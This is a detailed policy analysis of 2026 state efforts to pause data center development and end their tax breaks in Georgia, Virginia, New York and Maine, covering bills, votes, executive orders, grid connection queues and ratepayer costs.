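The Senate voted twice to end the exemption. On February 12 it voted 32 to 18 for SB 476, an income tax cut paid for partly by ending the data center exemption and other incentives, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Senate Votes to Slash Income Tax, End Data Center Breaks* (2026). On March 6 it passed SB 410, as AJC's *Georgia Legislature takes aim at data center tax breaks on Crossover Day* (2026) reported. The House preferred its own income tax bill, HB 463, which repealed several other tax breaks but kept the data center exemption. That killed SB 410,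 according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Break Survives Georgia Income, Property Tax Push*. The Senate never voted on SB 408.

The House's customer protection bill and the Senate's tax bill each died in the other chamber. No bill to regulate data centers or cut their tax break reached Kemp in 2026.

### The elections and Bottoms's promise

Construction sped up after the session. *Where they stand* (Bunch, 2026) reports that metro Atlanta had more data center space under construction in the first half of 2026 than any other part of the country. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then announced a 3,200 MW data center in Effingham County, near Savannah, equal to about a third of the capacity the commission had approved for the whole state. According to Sanders, Georgia Power said the deal would take $15 a month off a typical customer's bill but would not explain how, and it released the contract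 with heavy redactions.

US Senator Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, visited the county and called for a statewide moratorium. Under his plan, the state could lift the ban for individual projects that met conditions on utility bills, transparency and pollution, according to his office's *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*. Neither of the January bills let developers earn such an exemption.

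*How Brian Kemp became the champion of Georgia's data center future* (Bluestein, 2026) describes how Kemp, who could not run again, kept defending the industry even as governors elsewhere slowed it down. The candidates to replace him were less supportive. Bottoms, a former mayor of Atlanta, wanted a statewide pause while officials assessed the effects of data centers. The Republican nominee, Rick Jackson, proposed allowing a project only if it had local support, showed a financial benefit, paid its full utility costs, disclosed how it would operate and met strict environmental standards.

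Bottoms won on November 3. The same day, Hubbard kept his seat on the Public Service Commission and Democrat Shelia Edwards won another, giving the party a majority for the first time in more than 20 years. Edwards beat a Republican who had more than $3 million in support from pro-industry groups, according to Swartz. The new majority does not need the legislature to tighten the rule that Hufstetler called full of loopholes. One newly elected commissioner has already called for a moratorium, according to WSB-TV's *Newly elected PSC member supports data center moratorium* (2026). The commission could slow projects by refusing to approve new power plants, but it does not issue building permits.

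Bottoms may not be able to stop those permits either. Both January bills relied on a clause of the state constitution that lets the General Assembly restrict land use to protect natural resources. A governor acting alone does not have that power, and cities and counties control most zoning and permits. Lawyers at Eversheds Sutherland questioned whether Bottoms could impose a statewide moratorium by executive action, though they thought a temporary or narrower pause was possible, especially with the legislature's help. Republicans still control the Senate, according to *Data center crackdown emerges as Keisha Lance Bottoms’ first big test* (Bluestein, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026).

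On December 6, Bottoms told legislators she would sign an order pausing tax incentives for data centers and ask them to repeal the sales-tax exemption. She did not mention the moratorium, but her aides said she still intended to pursue it. The order could also face legal problems, because the exemption is written into state law. Repeal may be the easier request, since the Senate voted for it twice in 2026. The new session opens on January 11, 2027.

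## Virginia: a proposed pause in the largest data center market

Virginia's House Bill 1515 would have stopped counties and cities from giving final approval to new data centers until utilities had connected every data center waiting for power or until July 1, 2028, whichever came first. Its only sponsor was Delegate Irene Shin, a Democrat from Fairfax County. A House committee postponed the bill until 2027. Legislators passed narrower rules instead and argued into June over a tax exemption for data centers. They kept the exemption but added a tax on the electricity data centers use.

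### Which data centers and which approvals

The bill's text, published by the Virginia General Assembly, consists of a single prohibition and a definition. It would have barred local "final approval" of rezonings, special exceptions, special use permits, site plans and plans of development. It did not cover building permits, so a developer with an approved site plan could have gone ahead. Because the bill barred only final approval, counties could also have kept taking applications and holding hearings, ready to vote as soon as the pause ended.

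HB 1515's size threshold is in the state tax code. Virginia LIS's *Code of Virginia* defines a data center as a facility that primarily stores, manages and processes digital data and houses equipment that handles "at least one megawatt" of power and cooling capacity. That is a twentieth of the threshold in New York's bill, so HB 1515 would have covered most commercial data centers. It would not have covered a hospital's server room, because data processing is not a hospital's primary service.

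Shin took this definition from a section on local property taxes that helps explain why many counties welcome data centers. It lets counties and cities tax the computer equipment in data centers as a separate class of property, at a rate no higher than their general rate. Local officials value the equipment at a percentage of its original cost, so the tax base recovers each time an owner replaces aging servers. HB 1515 would therefore have restrained local governments that had a financial interest in approving data centers.

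### Two hundred data centers and a long queue

Northern Virginia has more than 200 data centers, the largest concentration in the world, according to MultiState (2026). The Alexandria Brief's *Data center moratorium bills stack up ahead of Virginia legislative session* (2026) reports more than 680 operating or planned across the state. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reported that the industry had invested more than $80 billion in Virginia in two years.

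The new electricity tax gives an idea of how much power the existing centers use. Legislators expected a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to raise $600 million a year, so the tax would have to apply to about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours annually. That is an average of 6,200 MW, or about as much electricity as 5 million American homes use.

Virginia Conservation Network's *HB1515 Talking Points* (2026) said Dominion Energy, the state's main utility, had contracts with data center customers for 47,000 MW. That is about a third of the capacity PJM bought for its region in the July auction. Around 10,000 MW had reached the last contract stage, and the network thought most of those projects already had local approvals.

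Many of the others may never open. But a 2024 study by the legislature's audit commission found that unrestricted growth would nearly triple Virginia's electricity demand. Appalachian Voices' *Virginia’s 2026 Legislative Session* (2026) reports that such growth could also add almost $40 to monthly household bills over 15 years.

### Why the queue would not have cleared

If HB 1515 had taken effect in July 2026, when most new Virginia laws do, Dominion would have had to connect nearly 2,000 MW a month to clear its list before the final date. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council wrote in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for: HB1515* that some customers in Northern Virginia faced a seven-year wait.

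The condition was also circular. A developer can request power before getting local approval. If the pause then blocked that approval, the developer could not build, the utility would have nothing to connect, and the request would stay pending. One such request could have kept the pause in force statewide unless the developer withdrew it.

The bill set no cutoff date for pending requests, so each new request would have joined the list that utilities had to clear. It also did not assign anyone to check the queues of all the state's utilities and declare them empty. The pause would almost certainly have run until July 1, 2028.

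Supporters still had a reason to tie the pause to the queue. Art Howe, writing for the residents' group SaveOrangeCountyVA, said Dominion supplied power based on engineering constraints, not the order of applications, so developers looked for sites near transmission lines, hoping to jump ahead. He said some projects got power within months while others waited seven years. Bolthouse said some finished data centers had no power, and called HB 1515 "a pro-orderly development bill."

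A pause would have let fewer newcomers build on such sites. But it would not have changed how Dominion chose whom to connect, so a latecomer that already had local approval could still have been connected first. WHRO (2026) reported that PJM's market monitor had recently urged PJM to stop connecting new data centers, a more direct remedy.

Piedmont Environmental Council's *Two Bills with potential to pause data center approvals* covers both HB 1515 and Delegate Josh Thomas's House Bill 155. HB 155 would have required very large electricity users to get a certificate from the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's utility commission, before operating. The commission would first have reviewed their effects on the grid, other customers' bills, public health and the environment. Thomas told Cardinal News (2026) that the state needed "an adult in the room" to examine PJM's forecasts. The bill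 would have addressed the power shortage more directly than HB 1515 and had no end date, but a House subcommittee rejected it.

### Residents who wanted the state to overrule their counties

Nearly all of the roughly 60 public comments on HB 1515 supported it, and about a third came from Goochland County, west of Richmond. The county's supervisors had created a "technology overlay district" in November 2025 to attract data centers to land near several housing developments. One resident wrote that a developer now wanted to add 900 acres to the district for an eight-building campus next to the resident's neighborhood. Others complained about noise, home values and water, and said supervisors had ignored months of objections.

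HB 1515 would have given these residents part of what they wanted. It would have left the overlay district in place but barred the county from giving final approval to site plans there, or to further data center rezonings, until the pause ended.

Residents of the Roanoke area objected to a Google project in Botetourt County. One said the county's supervisors had spent a year and a half on the deal without public input, and wanted a pause so that other communities would not have to catch up too. A commenter from Wythe County doubted that a two-year pause would clear the backlog but called it a start.

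Many of the Virginians who commented wanted the state to take away their counties' right to approve data centers, at least temporarily. The Maryland Municipal League had opposed a pause in its state because towns would lose that right.

The comments show who had organized, but they don't measure what most Virginians thought. At least one repeated the Virginia Conservation Network's talking points almost word for word. In a poll cited by Cardinal News, 63 percent of residents wanted laws requiring new data centers to use renewable or nuclear energy. Such laws would set a condition on building rather than pause it.

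### A bill that is still alive

On February 6, the House Rules Committee carried HB 1515 over to 2027, as its Studies Subcommittee had recommended by voice vote four days earlier.

BillTrack50 (2026) wrongly lists the bill as dead on March 14, the day the session ended. FastDemocracy's *HB 1515* (2026) shows that on July 21 the House listed the bill for the 2027 session. The delay shortens the proposed pause, which would still end on July 1, 2028. If legislators pass the bill unchanged and it takes effect in July 2027, the pause will last a year at most.

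Shin later helped stop Senate Bill 619, another bill aimed at the strain on the grid. It would have required large users to show that connecting them would not raise other customers' costs or threaten reliability. The bill passed the Senate, but a House subcommittee voted 9 to 0 on March 3 for Shin's motion to set it aside, according to Clean Virginia's *House subcommittee kills bills to address rising electric bills* (2026). Her reasons for the motion are unclear.

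### The bills that reached the governor

MultiState counted 61 data center bills in the 2026 session. Legislators sent 15 of them to Governor Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat. MultiState expected the other 46 to carry over to 2027, but fewer could, because committees had killed several, including HB 155 and SB 619.

The bills sent to Spanberger would let approvals continue while changing what large users pay and what they have to disclose:

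- HB 1393 tells Dominion to seek rates that charge the cost of new generating capacity to customers with a demand of 25 MW or more. Some large manufacturers and warehouses can stay on their usual rates, but data centers cannot.
- HB 284 tells two utilities to offer programs by 2029 in which customers of the same size can agree to adjust their electricity use. Other customers may not pay for the incentives.
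- HB 153 requires developers seeking zoning approval for facilities of 100 MW or more to study how much noise would reach homes and schools within 500 feet. Local governments may also ask about effects on water, farming and historic sites.
- HB 496 makes water utilities report how much they supply to data centers each month. SB 553 requires developers of industrial sites, including data centers, to estimate their yearly water use, so that local officials can consider it before they vote.

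HB 153 would give a county better information, but it would leave the decision with the supervisors the Goochland residents distrusted. Its size threshold is also a hundred times that of HB 1515.

Seltzer reported in *Data center regulation was a hot topic in General Assembly* that some advocates doubted the session's bills would do enough to control growth. One warned that power lines, reservoirs and other supporting infrastructure would affect 100 times as much land as the data centers. Studies of individual sites would miss much of that effect.

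The House put off a decision on SB 339, which had passed the Senate by a large majority. Senator Russet Perry, a Democrat from Loudoun County, wrote the bill to require the commission to examine whether other customers were subsidizing data centers. HB 1393 deals with the cost of new power plants, but SB 339 would also have covered transmission costs.

### How a tax break held up the budget

Virginia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2010, and the exemption is due to run until 2035. It was worth $1.6 billion in the latest fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026). Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office, but they disagreed so strongly about the exemption that the regular session ended without a budget.

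The Senate wanted to end the tax exemption on January 1, 2027. The House would have kept it for data centers that met environmental conditions. According to DLA Piper's summary, owners would have had to remove any on-site power plant that emits carbon dioxide, apart from backup generators, by July 2027, meet clean energy targets ten years before Dominion, and install cleaner backup generators by July 2031. A data center owner with a gas plant on site would therefore have lost the exemption, whereas under Maryland's HB 120 such a plant was a way to avoid the ban.

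MultiState reported that Senator Louise Lucas, who led the Senate's side, refused to put tax breaks for data centers ahead of working families. House Speaker Don Scott defended the union jobs the industry provides, and Spanberger said the state should honor its contracts with businesses.

Pause bills in other states may have strengthened the Senate's position. The industry had long defended its incentives by threatening to build elsewhere. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* reported that Senate Democrats thought this threat had weakened now that other states were considering restrictions or moratoriums.

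On June 16, the Senate's finance committee offered to keep the exemption in return for a fee on data centers' diesel generators. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) gives the fee as $35 to $45 per kilowatt and the expected revenue as $582 million in fiscal 2027. If owners paid the fee once that year, raising that amount would require 13,000 to 17,000 MW of diesel generators.

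The final deal replaced that fee with the electricity tax, which Governor Spanberger said in a statement she had proposed in the spring. Both chambers passed the budget on June 22. They approved her amendments on June 29, less than 48 hours before the new fiscal year, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia General Assembly approves Spanberger’s budget amendments, ending monthslong impasse* (2026).

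The tax runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2028, and the state can collect no more than $600 million a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). This cap is three-eighths of what the exemption costs. A 100 MW data center running at half its capacity would owe about $4.8 million a year before any refund.

Because the state refunds any revenue above the $600 million cap, new data centers add no revenue once the cap is reached and only reduce what each of the others pays. The tax therefore does little to discourage growth, and since the money goes to the state, it does not directly lower anyone's electricity bill. Andrews (2026) reported in *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk* that senators promised to keep fighting to repeal the exemption.

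### More pause bills for 2027

Spanberger acted against secrecy around data center projects in September but did not back a moratorium, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger takes aim at data center secrecy* (2026). By mid-October, legislators who wanted to go further had filed several pause bills for the session that opens in January.

One came from Perry, whose home county has long been the center of the industry. Her Senate Bill 843 would bar most of the same local approvals as HB 1515, for three years from July 1, 2027, according to Scott's *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia* (2026). Krishnan's *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that it would also block state permits for new data centers and related energy infrastructure. The state would use the time to plan for the effects on the grid,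 transmission lines and customers' bills, according to Potomac Local News' *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill* (2026).

A fixed term avoids the circular condition in Shin's bill. But Perry filed in October, which gave developers more than eight months to seek approvals before a pause could begin. On October 24, hundreds of people rallied in Richmond for a moratorium, according to *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers* (Nwoko, 2026).

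## New York: from a three-year bill to a one-year executive order

New York legislators wrote two pause bills in 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul then imposed her own pause by executive order. The first bill, Senate Bill 9144 (S9144), would have stopped every state and local permit for large data centers for more than three years, but it never left committee. The second, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, passed both chambers on June 4. It combines a one-year pause on state environmental permits with a long list of permanent rules. Hochul's order of July 14 is the only one of the three measures in force. It covers fewer data centers than either bill and leaves permanent rules for later.

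Some accounts merge the two bills. The February bill is S9144 in the Senate and A10141 in the Assembly, while the act that passed is S10642 and A11560. The Senate sponsor's announcement of the vote, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026), misprints the act's number as S.10462.

### The February bill: no permits until the rules are written

Senators Liz Krueger and Kristen Gonzalez introduced S9144 on February 6, and Assemblymember Anna Kelles sponsored the Assembly version. All three are Democrats, as are the eleven other senators who signed on, according to BillTrack50. Krueger's main argument was about electricity costs. On her State Senate page, she said it was simple but important to "hit the pause button on new energy-guzzling data centers."

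The bill covered any site capable of using 20 MW or more and counted adjoining sites under common control as one, so two neighboring 15 MW buildings with the same owner would have fallen under the ban. Vermont's bill was unclear on whether such buildings would be covered.

Under the bill, no state agency, county, town or public authority could have issued a new permit to site, build or start operating such a data center. The law firm DLA Piper, in *New York proposes moratorium on data center permits* (2026), noted that the ban would also have applied to projects already under construction if they needed further permits. A developer with a finished building but no permit to open it could have had to leave it idle for years. Buckley, Devlin and Prisco (2026), in *NYS proposes sweeping data center moratorium and regulatory review (S9144)*, judged the bill one of the broadest statewide pauses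 proposed in the country.

The bill would have required two agencies to study data centers during the pause and then write rules. The Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's environmental permits, would have prepared a generic environmental impact statement, a formal study of a whole class of projects rather than a single one. The statement would have covered electricity, water, farmland, noise, pollution and discarded equipment, and the DEC would have taken public comment for at least 120 days and held a hearing in each of nine regions. The Public Service Commission, the state's utility commission, would have reported within 18 months on how data centers affect electricity and gas rates.

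The text published by the New York State Senate set an earliest date for those rules but no deadline. If Hochul had signed the bill on July 1, 2026, it would have taken effect 30 days later. The DEC could not have issued its final rules before July 31, 2029, and the ban would have lasted another 90 days, until October 29. If either agency had taken until 2032 to finish, the ban would have lasted until then.

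This avoided the timing problem in the Oklahoma and Georgia bills, whose pauses could end before legislators had a chance to use the studies. But an agency that was short of staff or disliked data centers could have extended the ban by working slowly. The DEC could not have ended the ban early even if it had finished its rules in two years.

### Five bills become one in the last week

S9144 stayed in the Senate's Environmental Conservation Committee, but parts of it survived. In an August newsletter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), Kelles wrote that long budget negotiations had left legislators about a week for other policy. They merged five Assembly bills into one. Three were hers, including the February pause, and the other two came from Assemblymembers Didi Barrett, on protecting ratepayers, and Yudelka Tapia, on benefits for host communities. The labor terms don't seem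 to have come from any of the five.

Barrett became the lead sponsor in the Assembly and Gonzalez in the Senate. Gonzalez's announcement, published by the New York State Senate, lists an amended version of S9144 among the Senate bills she drew on. Krueger likewise said in *Senator Krueger's 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) that the act included "elements" of her bill.

The combined bill appeared late on June 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026). Democrats had acknowledged that they needed to respond to voters' worries about data centers before the November election. Both chambers passed the bill three days later, on the last scheduled day of the session.

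### A shorter pause, and a report that comes after it

The act would bar the DEC from approving any data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more for one year from the day the governor signs it. It would exempt renewals and modifications of existing permits, projects that have begun construction by that day, and facilities that a public research institution controls and uses for research.

Senator Dan Stec asked Gonzalez what would happen to a data center that was approved and under construction but not yet open. She answered that it could proceed if it already had its DEC permits. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) exempts a project under construction even if the developer still needs a DEC permit. The bill does not define when construction begins, which could lead to disputes over sites where a developer has only cleared the land.

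The act would also leave local permitting unchanged, which weakened one of the main arguments against it in the Senate. Senator Mario Mattera said the bill "supersedes all local laws," and Senator George Borrello said it would take decisions away from local governments. Gonzalez correctly replied that towns could still issue or refuse their own permits, although the February bill would have stopped them. Borrello's objection still had some merit for communities that want a data center, since a town's approval is of little use to a developer who cannot get a state permit.

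The DEC would have 18 months to finish an environmental report, six months longer than the pause. Borrello asked how the state could stop projects for a year when the answers would take a year and a half. According to the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026), Gonzalez said the sponsors had first wanted three years, and shortened both the pause and the study to balance them against economic development. She agreed that the study's schedule was aggressive.

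Gonzalez expected the study to inform bills in the next session, but that now looks unlikely. If Hochul signed the act in mid-December 2026, the pause would end in mid-December 2027 and the final report would be due in mid-June 2028. The 2026 session was scheduled to end on June 4. If the 2028 session followed a similar calendar, legislators would not take up the findings until January 2029. A draft would come earlier, because the public must have at least 120 days to comment on it.

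### The rules that would outlast the pause

The mismatch matters less than it would have in Georgia, because much of the act does not depend on the report. The act's permanent rules have three size thresholds, and some would apply to data centers that are already running.

- **Energy efficiency (1 MW and above):** State energy officials would have a year to set goals for design and operation, including the reuse of waste heat. Existing data centers would get two years to comply.
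- **Renewable power (5 MW and above):** At least a third of a data center's electricity would have to come from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040. Owners would also have to generate as much renewable power on site as is feasible.
- **Labor (5 MW and above):** Builders would have to pay prevailing wages, meaning the standard local rate for each trade, unless a project labor agreement covers the work. They would also have to use apprentices or trainees, and American iron and steel.
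- **Public hearings (20 MW and above):** A developer would have to hold a hearing in a host community at least three months before the DEC issues a permit, and pay for it. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with details of the project's expected energy and water use and any public subsidies.
- **Community benefits (20 MW and above):** New data centers, and existing ones that add at least 20 MW, would pay for things like heat pumps, rooftop solar and batteries for residents, as well as local infrastructure. They would also have to prevent harm to local water supplies.

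Under the act, the Public Service Commission would set the size of the community payments after weighing residents' preferences and the data center's expected demand. Developers therefore cannot yet tell whether the program would cost them a little or a lot.

According to the February bill's findings, data centers often take new renewable power that would otherwise have helped close fossil fuel plants. The act's renewable requirement does not prevent this, because owners can meet their quota through contracts with wind or solar farms that already exist. A data center could therefore comply by buying power that another customer would have used, without reducing the state's emissions.

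The act goes furthest on electricity costs. Each utility would have to put data centers of 20 MW or more in a separate customer class and charge that class for everything built to serve it. The commission would also have to make data centers cover any increase in energy prices that they cause, and recalculate the amount every year. New York's grid operator serves only New York, so this charge is more practical there than in a PJM state such as Maryland.

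These charges could take effect well after the pause ends. The commission could not approve another rate change for a utility without the new customer class, but utilities would have until June 1, 2030, to put it fully into effect. Large data centers take time to build, so few of those permitted in 2028 would use much power before then.

### How the parties voted

The Assembly passed the act 102 to 39 and the Senate 44 to 16. The tracking site PolicyRisk, in *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, gives the Senate vote as 43 to 17. The counts differ because, as the Senate's record shows, the secretary first read Senator Pamela Helming's name among those voting no, then corrected it to a yes.

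Fifteen Republican senators and one Democrat, Christopher Ryan from the Syracuse area, voted no. Because Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats, at least four Republicans must have voted yes, and Helming was one of them. Newsday described the voting as largely along party lines. In the Assembly, PolicyRisk lists one Republican co-sponsor, Anil Beephan Jr.

Several senators spoke about particular projects. Rachel May, a Democrat, represents Lysander, a town of 23,000 people near Syracuse where a developer had proposed a 300 MW data center. The town board had adopted a six-month pause, but May said residents were calling for the state to step in. She cited an estimate that the center would use twice as much water as the whole town does now. Patricia Fahy described a 180 MW proposal that had surprised residents of the Capital Region.

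Gustavo Rivera, a Bronx Democrat, told the senators voting no that data centers would go to their districts, not his. His remark fairly describes where the open land is, but it also supports Borrello's argument that the affected communities should decide.

Borrello blamed New York's high electricity prices on the state's energy policy. He said that northern Virginia had about 550 data centers and New York at most 140, yet power in Virginia cost half as much. His Virginia figure is well above MultiState's count of more than 200, but he is right that data centers cannot explain why New York's prices were already high. His comparison is little help in estimating how much the projects now waiting for power would add to those prices.

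### Hochul acts on her own

Hochul had not sought a statewide pause. She had promoted New York as a center for AI, and shortly before the vote she said municipalities should decide the question, according to News From The States. In the Senate debate, Republican Mark Walczyk asked twice whether Gonzalez had negotiated the bill with the governor's office. Gonzalez said only that she had worked it out with her colleagues, Senate leaders and the Assembly.

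On July 13, a coalition urged Hochul to sign the act immediately, in a letter published by Food & Water Watch (2026). The next day she signed Executive Order No. 62 instead. In *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, King (2026) quotes her saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill." Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* lists the order's other reasons as grid reliability, limited grid capacity, fresh water and the wider environment.

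The order tells the DEC to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications to build or expand data centers that can use 50 MW or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. It applies only to discretionary permits, which the agency has some freedom to refuse. It exempts some data centers, including those used mainly for manufacturing, medical care or education. Hochul could do this without the legislature because the DEC is a state agency that answers to her. The order does not affect local permits, over which a governor acting alone would have had less authority, as Keisha Lance Bottoms may find in Georgia.

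Under the order, a developer who already had the necessary DEC permits could start or continue building a large data center. The Associated Press overstated the order's reach in *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) when it reported that nobody could build one in the state for up to a year.

The length of the pause is also uncertain. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) that the order has no fixed deadline and that the pause runs until the Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement. Hochul estimates that the study will take a year, and both Axios, in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026), and Thompson Hine describe the pause as lasting up to a year. If the study takes 18 months, the pause will too, unless she changes the order.

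| | February bill (S9144/A10141) | June act (S10642/A11560) | Executive Order No. 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December | Never left committee | Passed; awaiting Hochul's decision | In force since July 14 |
| Size covered | 20 MW or more | 20 MW or more | 50 MW or more |
| Approvals stopped | All new state and local permits | DEC approvals | Discretionary DEC permits |
| End of the pause | At least three years and four months after signing; no latest date | One year after signing | When the impact statement is finished; Hochul expects about a year |
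| Projects under construction | Covered if they still need a permit | Exempt | Covered if their DEC application is incomplete |
| Study | DEC impact statement and a commission report on rates | DEC report within 18 months | Department of Public Service impact statement, no deadline |
| Permanent rules | Agencies must write them before the pause can end | Many are in the act itself | None yet; Hochul plans bills for 2027 |

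The order is the weakest of the three in most respects, but it is stricter than the act on unfinished projects. The order has no exemption for projects that have started construction, according to a DLA Piper analysis cited by the trade outlet Facilities Dive. Whether the pause applies to them depends on how far their DEC applications have progressed. Unlike the act, the order also ties the end of the pause to the end of the study. But it does not require any rules to be in place by then, so if the department finishes the study before the legislature or the agencies act on its findings, the DEC can resume issuing permits under the existing rules.

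### Twelve thousand megawatts waiting to connect

According to news reports, the order could affect 39 pending applications. The number of data centers waiting for electricity may differ, because developers apply separately to the DEC and to the New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's grid.

The order cites nearly 12,000 MW of requests in the grid operator's queue as of May 2026, more than 8,000 MW of which arrived in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). In June, Gonzalez gave the Senate a lower figure of about 28 large data centers totaling 9,682 MW, and said they would increase the industry's demand in the state elevenfold. These projects average about 346 MW each, far above both the 20 MW and the 50 MW thresholds.

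Supporters of a pause have compared the queue with household electricity use. The February bill equated 9,000 MW with about double the electricity used by all New York households, while Kelles's newsletter described 12,000 MW as almost double, so at least one comparison is wrong. If developers built all 12,000 MW and the centers used half of it, in line with the national estimate, the centers would draw an average of 6,000 MW, about as much as 5 million typical American homes. Even at half use, that would be a major addition to one state's grid.

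Many of the projects will not be built, with or without a pause. Senator Jeremy Zellner told colleagues that hundreds of residents had packed a meeting in Tonawanda, near Buffalo, the day before the vote to question a data center planned for a former coke plant. That project was already on hold. Zellner said other projects were moving ahead in Niagara and under discussion in Genesee County.

### What the order leaves out

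Critics first objected to the order's size threshold. One, quoted by CNHI, said developers were proposing several facilities below 50 MW and asked the state to strengthen its rules for those between 5 and 50 MW. In late August, Gonzalez urged Hochul to sign the act because it starts at 20 MW, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026), a staff report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com. The business group Upstate United, however, opposed any pause.

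The higher threshold probably exempts only a small share of the planned megawatts, given the size of the projects in the queue, but the exemption could matter much more to a particular town. A 45 MW data center running at full power uses as much electricity as about 36,000 average homes, and its developer can still get a DEC permit. The threshold also gives developers of mid-sized projects a reason to stay just below 50 MW.

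The lack of permanent rules is more serious. The order does not create a separate customer class, set renewable quotas or require payments to host communities. Ratepayers may still get some protection. Gonzalez told the Senate that the Public Service Commission was already examining similar questions, and the order adds to that work. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026), the Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, on connecting large users to the grid, and must publish a white paper with a comprehensive proposal by February 12, 2027.

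Those dates apply to the proceeding on grid connections, not to the impact statement that determines when the pause ends. The white paper could still help legislators in 2027, when Hochul plans to propose bills on tax incentives for very large data centers and on who pays for the infrastructure they need. Her announced plan does not include renewable quotas or wage rules, so the act remains the more direct way to enact them.

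In September, Hochul added her own rules on transparency, safety and incident reporting for data center developers and operators, according to Hallum (2026) in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*. The rules would give the state more information about data centers but would not settle how much the centers should pay.

### The act waits on Hochul's desk

New York's legislature passes most of its bills near the end of the session, and the governor acts on them over the rest of the year. In 2026 there were more than 750 bills. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) listed the data center act at the top of those still undecided at the start of September. In late November, Governor Hochul finished a batch of bills, signing 40 and vetoing 21 (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). In early December, lawmakers were still urging her to sign the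 data center act.

If the governor signed the bill, it would extend the pause to data centers between 20 and 50 MW and start the timetable for the permanent rules. The executive order would remain in effect, so projects above 50 MW that are subject to both pauses would have to wait until both ended.

Hochul could also sign the act in return for a chapter amendment, an agreement that the legislature will change the law soon afterward. During the debate, Gonzalez had described this process as when the governor gets to negotiate. Hochul could use it to seek a higher threshold or lighter duties while keeping the rest of the act.

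The third choice is a veto, which the law firm Hodgson Russ expected by the end of the year (*Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*). The act received 44 votes in the Senate, where an override takes 42, and 102 in the Assembly, where it takes 100. To override a veto, all but two of the act's supporters in each chamber would have to be willing to defy the governor. They would also have to return to Albany before the current legislature's term ends on December 31. After that, supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

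## Maine's vetoed pause and the bills in other states

Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on data centers in April 2026, seven weeks before New York's did. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, said a pause was appropriate but vetoed the bill because it would have stopped a project at a closed paper mill. Legislators in at least nine other states filed pause bills in 2026, but none of those bills had reached a floor vote by early June.

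### LD 307: no approvals until November 2027

Representative Melanie Sachs, a Democrat from Freeport, sponsored the bill, Legislative Document 307 (LD 307). It reached the legislature's joint energy committee in January 2025 as a placeholder without details, and the committee did not vote on a full text until March 2026, according to LegiScan's *ME LD307*.

The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* contains the pause that both chambers adopted. Until November 1, 2027, it would have barred municipalities and state bodies from approving the development, construction or operation of any data center with a load of 20 MW or more. Reuters' *A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill* (2026) gives the end date as October 2027, probably because the last day of the pause would have been October 31.

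The bill would have barred officials from even accepting applications, which Virginia's bill would have allowed. But like Vermont's bill, it did not say whether neighboring buildings counted as one data center.

The bill would also have created a study council made up of the state's energy commissioner and 13 members from state agencies, utilities, local government, labor, an environmental group and the Wabanaki Alliance, a coalition of tribal nations. The council's report was due on February 1, 2027, nine months before the pause was to end, so legislators could have acted on it in their 2027 session. Under Georgia's longer bill, legislators would have had almost no chance to do the same with that state's study.

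Maine had few data centers to pause. The Sun Journal reported that the state's first large one was in development at the former Loring Air Force Base, while proposals in Wiscasset and Lewiston had failed. Sachs said she wrote the pause to let the Loring project continue. But the text did not exempt it, so the project would have had to rely on approvals it already held.

### The paper mill in Jay

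When the Androscoggin Mill in Jay, a town in western Maine, closed in 2023, it accounted for an estimated 22 percent of the town's tax base, according to the Maine Governor's Office (*Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*). The site's owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, wanted to turn it into an 82 MW data center, about four times the size at which the pause would have applied.

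In her veto letter (Maine Governor's Office, 2026), Mills put the investment at $550 million. She expected more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, which works out to at most $5.5 million per permanent job. She also said the developers would avoid harm to ratepayers by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment.

Tony McDonald, a principal in JGT2, told the town's select board in March that "the moratorium would kill this project," The Maine Monitor reported. It might have, but not necessarily. McDonald told the Sun Journal that he had the permits to start construction but not the ones he would need to finish. If construction had lasted past October 2027, he could have applied for the rest after the pause. But he would have had to commit the money without knowing what rules legislators might write.

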